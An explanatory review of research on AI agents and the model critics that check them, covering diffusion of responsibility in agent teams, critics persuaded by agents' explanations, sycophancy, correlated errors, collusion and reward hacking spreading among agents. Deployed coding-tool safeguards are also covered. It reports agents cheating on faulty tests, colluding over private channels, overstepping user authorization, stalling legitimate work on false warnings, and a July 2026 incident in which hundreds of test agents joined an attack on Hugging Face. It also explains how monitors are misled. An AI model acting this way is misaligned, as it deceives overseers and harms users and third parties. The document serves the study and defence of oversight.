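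In each team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and assigned each to a coder. Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by one agent on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1.

Adding review did not reliably close the gap, even though a coder could finish a module only after a reviewer approved it. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried instructing the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. One possible reason for the failure is that if no reviewer runs the assembled program, each would catch almost none of the faults that appear only there, and eight such reviewers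 with vetoes would together still catch almost none.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents.

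In the most reliable remedy, the manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to edit any file. The table shows average gains in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The middle column shows how much of the sepsis gain remains after a statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and fixing. The last column is for a second task, building a news recommender, where the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

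| Set-up | Sepsis gain | Sepsis gain after adjustment | News gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, the adjustment removes most of the safety lead's advantage, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by ensuring that someone tested and repaired the complete program. The document worked differently, probably by making the coders more cautious about their own modules. This explanation is less certain than the gains themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the set-ups but only observed the agents' behavior.

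The lead helped much less on the news task, where its gain of 1.5 points was indistinguishable from zero. Diffusion of responsibility also explained little of the gap there. Combining the lead and the document still helped, but with Opus 4.6 the team scored 8 points below a single agent.

A safety lead does more than a critic with a veto. It can rewrite other agents' work and must look for problems without waiting for someone to submit them. Authority alone does not seem to explain its success on the sepsis task. In another version, the researchers told all eight coders to take personal responsibility for the whole system and fix any safety problem in any module, which is much the same task the lead had alone. This did not reliably close the gap.

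## Can an agent persuade its critic to approve a mistake?

An agent can often persuade a model critic to approve a mistake, and an ordinary explanation of why the work is right may be enough. Persuasion means a change of verdict caused by the agent's words rather than by evidence about the action. Suppose an agent proposes to cancel an economy ticket and the critic rejects the cancellation. If the critic approves after the agent points to an insurance record it had overlooked, evidence changed the verdict. If the agent merely writes that the customer clearly qualifies and the critic then approves, the agent has persuaded it. An experiment can isolate persuasion by changing the agent's words while keeping the action and the evidence the same.

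The consequences depend on the critic's authority. If a critic with a veto is persuaded to approve a mistake, the action goes ahead with an approval on record, which may discourage anyone from checking it later. If the critic can only comment, the agent doesn't need to persuade it. The critic must instead persuade the agent, which may dismiss a sound warning or follow a mistaken one.

### How explanations change verdicts

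In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Each model judged the same 96 wrong and 84 right answers with and without an explanation. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were step-by-step reasoning, and some used deliberate persuasion techniques. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

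| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasion techniques worked no better than a plain justification, so an agent could mislead its critic unintentionally, by explaining a mistaken answer. The explanation did have to support the particular answer. A model accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they came with generic filler.

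An explanation could make a critic worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it could make the critic more lenient towards both. If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *R* is the share of right answers rejected, and *z* converts a share into its position on the standard normal curve, the two effects are changes in

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

strictness = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Explanations lowered average strictness by 0.39 to 0.45 and left average discrimination almost unchanged. They mostly made the critics more lenient.

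Leniency can be useful when bad actions are rare. With plain justifications, the models rejected 12.7 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and 10.7 fewer of every 100 right ones. If a gate changed in the same way and 5% of the agent's actions were bad, its errors would do less total harm unless allowing a bad action did more than about 16 times as much harm as blocking a good one. But a designer who wants a more lenient critic can adjust its threshold directly, rather than let its strictness depend on how well the agent under review argues.

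Some newer models resisted persuasion better. Explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 percentage points in the eight open models, and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they read explanations, although Luna rejected fewer on a second dataset. Being able to answer the question protected models only partly. On easy questions that the models answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling the models to judge conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model.

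Explanations also affect judgements of whole tasks. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent that gave confident, misleading reasons for its actions succeeded about as often as it did without them, but two model judges overstated its success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points. Passing doubtful cases to a person may not solve the problem. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found that model-written arguments for and against an answer shifted both people's and models' ratings of its plausibility.

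### Hiding the agent's words

A designer can prevent this kind of persuasion by hiding what the agent says from the critic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model critic that reviews a coding agent's riskier actions in place of a person. The critic sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the critic into a bad decision. It also removes the tool results, which may contain hostile instructions.

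Anthropic compared this version with two others on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The critic caught fewer of these actions when it was also shown the prose and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it was shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it wasn't shown their requests.

The test is weak evidence for hiding the agent's prose. Anthropic gives no figures for the other two versions, and the test set contains only 52 actions. The comparison also added the prose and the tool results at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from persuasion. Anthropic acknowledges that a longer transcript may simply be harder to read.

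Hiding this material also deprives the critic of context. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the critic cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up. In the airline example, a critic without tool results would not know whether the ticket was insured, so it could not apply the cancellation policy. The approach therefore suits questions about what the user authorized better than questions about whether the facts permit an action. To check the facts, the critic could look up the booking itself without reading the agent's account.

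Hiding the agent's prose also doesn't help if the critic misreads the user. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the critic recognized the danger but treated something in the session as broader consent than it was. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

### How far senior agents follow their reviewers

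A critic may also rely on reviews from other agents. In Xie and colleagues' simulated peer review, three vague reviews opposed a paper's real outcome and one detailed review supported it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, with rates from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

The agents would have made some of these decisions without the reviews. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with its real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 points of the 48%. By the same calculation, the reviews had no net effect on Opus 5 but raised GLM-5.3's figure by 47 points. Removing the numerical scores barely changed the results, which suggests the agents were responding to the text of the reviews.

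The agents also favoured detailed reviews. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, the final decision followed the detailed side more often than agents that saw only the paper would have done:

| Detailed reviews argue | Decision follows detailed side | Same decision from the paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| For the real outcome | 86% | 69% |
| Against the real outcome | 51% | 31% |

Detail influenced the agents about equally, whichever side it supported. Some of that influence may be reasonable, because a detailed review cites parts of the paper that the agents can check. But if the real outcome is a fair guide, the agents did not reliably use the detail to work out which side was right.

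Agents gave in more often to larger majorities. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, they followed a vague majority in 28% of cases when it outnumbered the dissenter two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

Instructing the agents to weigh arguments instead of counting votes reduced their agreement with the vague majority from 48% to 28%, slightly below the rate at which they reached the same decision from the paper alone. It also made them more independent when the reviewers were right, lowering their agreement with a detailed majority that supported the real outcome from 99% to 91%.

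False claims had much less influence when the agent could check them. In simulated Supreme Court cases, Xie and colleagues planted a procedural error in one lawyer's argument and left the correct fact in the case record. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the error. The models may have remembered some of these real cases, so the result does not prove that they checked the record.

Senior agents can also make evidence sound stronger when they pass it on. In simulated parliamentary inquiries, their reports left out both limitations a witness had stated, such as a small sample, for 39% of the claims they cited. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as an omission, so the rate is uncertain. A critic that reads only such a report may approve a conclusion that the original testimony does not support.

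### Agents that give way to each other

Agents that debate a question can settle on a wrong answer because they agree too readily. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) call this sycophancy, meaning that an agent puts harmony ahead of its role in the debate. They had Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debate multiple-choice questions in groups of two or three. Debaters abandoned correct answers more often in groups that another model rated as more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.90 on one of the two tests.

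In two-agent debates where one side started with the right answer, a judge with the final say still chose a wrong answer 36% to 46% of the time, only somewhat better than a coin toss. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable had little effect on accuracy. The best results generally came from mixing agreeable debaters with more independent ones.

An agent may yield to others even when they offer no reasons. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer questions, read answers from six simulated colleagues, and then answer again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the colleagues were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This difference may arise partly because the questions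 a model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

Following a unanimous group makes sense if its members reached their answers independently, but adds little if they copied one another. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that in debates among ten copies of a small model, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent revise its work alone, and were no more accurate.

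The remedy depends on why an agent yields. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes models that yield despite being certain from those that yield because they are unsure. Better evidence should help an unsure critic, but it may do little for one that is already certain. Asking for accuracy may not work either. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), encouraging debaters to value correctness over agreement did not reduce how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones.

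Voting offers little protection if every critic reads the same misleading message. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models vote on whether content was harmful. Before voting, each model read a message in which six simulated colleagues either abstained or all gave the wrong verdict. The wrong verdicts raised the share of harmless items the panel flagged from 43% to 100%, but raised the share of harmful items it missed only from 6.3% to 7.7%. When the colleagues contradicted a model's own view, the model followed them 75% of the time if they said "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if they said "safe".

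Group pressure therefore made these critics block safe content far more often than it made them approve harmful content. A claim of authority, however, could lead them to approve it. When a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, one model reversed 99% of its correct verdicts, three others reversed between a third and three-quarters, and two reversed none. Newer models were not consistently more resistant to group pressure. In a small test, wrong colleagues made GPT-4.1 mini reverse 8% to 20% of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, compared with 12% to 58% for the later GPT-5.4 mini. Collecting each critic's vote before it sees any shared discussion would avoid group pressure.

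### False warnings

When a design relies on advice, a mistaken warning can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* with 51 tasks in which an unreliable source falsely claimed that the agent must not proceed. The warnings came from material the agent read during the task, not from a critic, but the agent still had to decide whether to believe them, as it would with a critic's advice. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

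| Agent | Original instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious instructions harmed Gemini the most, although it had been the least affected without them. Without false warnings, Gemini completed 96% of tasks under either set of instructions, so a test that didn't include false warnings would not have revealed the problem. A designer who measured only how often agents heed correct warnings could even mistake this caution for an improvement.

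A model's decision can depend on wording as much as on the facts. Xiao described the same legal restriction either as an urgent warning or as a set of plain facts. DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks when it read the warning and in none when it read the facts, even though it should have stopped in both cases. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The pattern was inconsistent in a second group of tasks, which involved publishing documents.

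Agents did better when their instructions told them to check a warning against official records or the document itself before stopping. On 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, completion rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100% for Gemini, 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, and 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Much of this gain only undid the harm from the cautious instructions, since Gemini had completed all 15 tasks with its original ones. GPT-5.4 completed 38% of the publishing tasks when told to check and 50% under its original instructions.

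Checking also requires a record that the agent can trust. In these tests, the researcher accurately labeled how reliable each source was, but a deployed system would have to establish this itself. In the publishing tasks, agents told to check warnings still disclosed real secrets in 6 of 21 cases, compared with 9 of 21 under their original instructions.

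## Do critics collude with the agents they check?

Critics sometimes approve bad work in ways that look like collusion, but there is little evidence so far that they conspire with the agents they check. There is better evidence that models judge their own work leniently and that similar models make the same mistakes, and both problems can do the same damage as collusion.

Suppose the airline agent proposes to cancel an uninsured ticket against policy, and a critic running on the same model approves. Both may have misread the policy in the same way. The critic may have been lenient because its own model wrote the proposal. Or it may have recognized the breach and approved anyway, to serve a goal it shares with the agent. The log looks the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires an experiment.

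| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | Have the critic solve the task itself | It makes the agent's mistake |
| Leniency | Present the same proposal as the critic's own work and as someone else's | It is more generous to its own |
| Deliberate coordination | Change whether the agents can communicate or gain from an approval | It approves work that it otherwise rejects |

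The last test is the least conclusive, because a critic can learn to approve whatever earns a reward without any agreement with the agent. Messages or written reasoning that show a shared plan would strengthen the case for collusion.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models were lenient toward their own work. Each model wrote a code patch and rated it, either in the same response or in its next turn. It also rated the same patch in a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message. In the new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same response, mainly because the models overrated patches that failed. In one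 test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve the code when they rated it within the original conversation.

Telling a model that it had written the patch barely changed its ratings. The bias came from the layout of the conversation, and it was much weaker when the researchers put another model's patch in the same position. A developer who tests a critic on prepared examples could therefore miss the problem. Moving the review to a new conversation largely avoided the bias, but longer reasoning did not reliably help. Khullar and colleagues note that the models were very unlikely to be scheming, so a failure that looks like collusion is not strong evidence of intent to collude.

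A model still prefers its own style in a new conversation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared models' rankings of their own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so earlier figures on this self-preference should be read with caution. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *UDA* (2025) found a similar spread on one set of questions, from models that underrated their own answers by 38% to models that overrated them by 90%.

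The evidence on sibling models is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference for the sibling's output in nine of twelve pairings of Qwen-based models, but *Play Favorites* found no family preference among Llama or Mistral models. These studies measure scores and rankings, and a small bias in a score may not change a decision to approve or block.

### Shared mistakes, and whether another developer helps

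Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected from random guessing) and 42% on the other (13% expected).

Suppose a critic checks answers by solving the questions itself, and it also gets half of the questions the agent missed wrong. If the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic would approve 30% of the agent's mistakes. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve 17%.

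Choosing a model from another company reduces this overlap only a little. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some questions have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, so any model would be marked wrong on them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 science questions. The models also tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked again, so a critic's confidence would have been a poor warning of these errors.

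Polling many models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally, so shared errors are not the only reason for its lower score.

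Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested more directly whether a different model makes a better critic. They had 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge one another's solutions. They measured

verifier gain = (share of approved answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

Suppose a critic can veto an agent's answers, and the agent makes fresh attempts until the critic approves one. The agent is right 60% of the time, and the critic approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the approved answers are then right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the critic shares more of the agent's mistakes and approves 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

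Gains were smallest when models judged their own work, larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Critics approved more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the agent's. Stronger models were better critics of other families but no better at improving their own work. One likely reason is that the newer ones already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

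These results favour a critic from another model family, but not necessarily from another developer, since Lu and colleagues counted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families. Critics also helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

### Collusion in teams of agents

Agents can also learn to approve each other's work without checking it. In the game studied in *PROVE* (2026), two agents do their own tasks and review each other's, and each must reject the other's work until it has seen the evidence. But the feedback on a verdict depends on whether the work was correct, and the work is correct in 87% of episodes. An agent that properly rejects unverified work is therefore usually marked wrong, and it learns to approve without checking. *PROVE* calls this collusion because both agents earn rewards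 and neither verifies anything. However, the feedback is enough to explain the behavior, and a developer could create the same habit by scoring a critic only on how often its approvals turn out well.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents collude without being told to. Teams of agents worked on cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, and the researchers gave two randomly chosen members a private channel. They ran the same tasks with and without the channel on 19 models, then examined what the pair wrote and measured whether the pair gained at the others' expense.

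The private channel raised the average collusion score for the pair's messages by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The channel did not detectably change their actions. The pair gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. When the researchers instructed the pair to maximize their joint reward, that number rose to 15.

Even the increase in collusive talk is open to question. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the two agents avoid choosing the same job, which could be ordinary teamwork. In a longer test, GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage from the channel, but the researchers picked that model because it had already shown a large effect. None of these teams had a critic with a veto, so the rates of collusion between peers may not apply to an agent and its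 reviewer.

### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

Bad behaviour can spread through a team of agents without any agreement between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass was therefore reward hacking, which means cheating by exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a good score.

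Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted less strongly:

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
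|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

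Vaid then replaced the automatic label with a critic, a second copy of Luna that read each submission. The critic approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model with the cheaters did not make it lenient towards a clear breach of the rules. Yet of the 172 agents that next saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated. In the experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

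Rejection did help, since agents were far more likely to copy an accepted cheat than a rejected one. But a rejected cheat still showed them code that passed the test. Persuasion cannot explain the copying, because a message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect. Nor can loyalty to an agent's own work, because agents copied a teammate's cheat more often than the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.

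Stopping a submission from taking effect is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it. Visible rejected work can raise the proportion of proposals that are bad, and a weaker critic would then let more of them through. If 7% of submissions are cheats and the critic misses a fifth of them, 1.4% of all submissions are cheats that get through. If 34% are cheats, that share rises to 6.8%. Each accepted cheat could then set off many more, which increases the harm from a missed error and strengthens the case for blocking doubtful work. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record is a sensible precaution, although Vaid did not test whether it stops the spread.

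Advice from honest teammates worked well if it came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference.

The habit was also weaker when only written notes carried over to later work. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation may therefore help the working agent as well as the critic. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work.

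### Agents that veto one another

An incident in July 2026 gives much clearer evidence of deliberate coordination. Agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking skill were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that assigned work to one another and sometimes risked failing their own task to help the group. Their main goal was to get a passing score from the test's automated scorer on tasks that were often impossible. The scorer, which was the checker in this case, took no part in the collusion.

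The agents also developed rules for restraining each other. They used words such as "hold", "veto", "stop" and "owner" to manage shared files and avoid interfering with each other's work. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file whose owner had gone silent. It announced a countdown for objections and replaced the file when none came. The owner later thanked it.

These vetoes were closer to advice, because they worked only if other agents chose to respect them. Some agents ignored holds, and one found that someone had changed a shared repository after it had asked for a hold. Another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when nobody replied in time. A proper gate would have blocked the step until someone approved it.

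One veto did stop a harmful act. An agent that had found email credentials asked the group whether it should write to a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. METR gives no figure for how often agents respected vetoes, and it relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, so this case may be unusual.

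The group's vetoes did not stop the attack itself. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Many of those that joined recognized that it was outside their task. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

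## How do deployed coding tools divide veto and advice?

Deployed coding tools usually let a critic block an agent's riskier actions but only advise on the code the agent writes. Two well-documented examples of critics that can block actions are Auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code. Some companies have recently gone further and let an AI reviewer block changes to their code, or approve them without a human.

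### The veto in Codex

Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and the network connections it can make. By default, the agent must ask the user before it does anything outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI released in April 2026. A second agent answers the requests in the user's place, after considering what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Actions that the sandbox allows run without review.

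OpenAI illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the critic | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In the default mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user, so the critic reduced interruptions by a factor of 240. The ratios depend on the work and the sandbox setup.

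The snapshot does not show whether the seven denials were correct. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 such requests, so users might have allowed nearly everything it stopped. Some of those denials could still be right, because users often approve requests without reading them closely.

OpenAI measured recall mostly on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting or making an irreversible change. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and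 colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. Mistakes an agent makes on its own may be harder to recognize than these test cases.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because human and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. They also do not claim that it defends against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Such an agent could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the critic does not review actions.

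### The two stages in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Its permission rules first let through read-only tools, edits to files inside the project, and specific commands the user has allowed. The critic reviews the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let an agent run almost anything without review.

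The critic works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. An action is therefore blocked only if both stages object, much like a pair of critics in which the second must confirm the first one's veto. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
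|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed errors, 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed errors, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but also lets through about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

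The value of the second stage depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second stage would avoid about 809 false blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. A false block usually just makes the agent retry, while deleting a production database could easily do more harm than 780 retries. The second stage is therefore easier to justify for routine coding than for work on live systems.

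Anthropic designed the critic mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes. Its default policy has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and running code from untrusted sources. The critic treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized unless the user's words cover it. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, it is not authorized to delete every remote branch whose name matches a pattern, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

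### Where Claude Code only warns

In Claude Code, the main agent can delegate part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. A critic reviews the assignment before the subagent starts and can deny it. When the subagent finishes, the critic reads the full record of its actions, but if it finds a problem it only adds a security warning to the results.

The first check needs a veto because a subagent treats the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user. If the main agent hands over a job the user never requested, every later step will look authorized, so the critic has to block the job before the record of what the user requested is lost.

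The second check looks for a subagent that started out harmless but was hijacked by a prompt injection while it worked. By the time this check runs, the subagent's actions have already passed through the ordinary gate and taken effect. Discarding the results would lose any good work without undoing the harm. A warning keeps the work but relies on the main agent to treat it with suspicion, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the main agent heeds these warnings.

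Claude Code treats outside text the same way. A separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool results for hostile instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads any it finds. If the agent follows the instructions anyway, the critic can still veto the resulting action.

### What happens after a denial

Both tools return the critic's reasons to the agent and tell it to find a safer approach without working around the block. This often lets the agent finish the task, as the research on retries would suggest. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

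The tools also limit how often an agent can try. The table draws on OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation for Codex and Anthropic's description of auto mode.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive denials allowed | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 10 in the last 50 reviews | 20 in a session |
| At the limit | Interrupts the agent's current turn | Asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present |

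The limit of 20 can stop a very long session even if the agent has done nothing wrong. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. With the first stage alone, it would reach the limit after about 235. Codex's limit depends on the recent rate of denials, so occasional mistakes do not accumulate in the same way. Either limit could still stop an agent early if the critic made the same mistake repeatedly.

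A Codex user can also approve a denied action. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the critic reviews it again, taking the user's decision into account. It may still refuse if the policy does not let users overrule that type of denial. Claude Code has a similar category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. In both tools, the critic's veto can therefore bind the user as well as the agent, but only while the user keeps that mode on.

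The two critics also work from different evidence. The Codex critic reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can look up missing facts itself, although it rarely does. Anthropic withholds both the messages and the tool results from Claude Code's critic to keep the agent from persuading it. By August 2026, Anthropic had restored some of this context in a safer form. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, software now shows the critic which changes could be lost.

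### The case for replacing human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mainly argues that people make poor critics when they must approve one command after another. Users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe, but a trial gave stronger evidence.

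A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases. When the critic judged the same commands, it blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Critic blocked | Critic allowed |
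|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the critic allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests.

The trial probably understates how well people protect their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose. All the planted commands were dangerous, so the trial didn't measure how often the testers or the critic would block safe ones. People may also do better when a tool asks them fewer, more meaningful questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, although they may reject a plan because of preference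 rather than safety.

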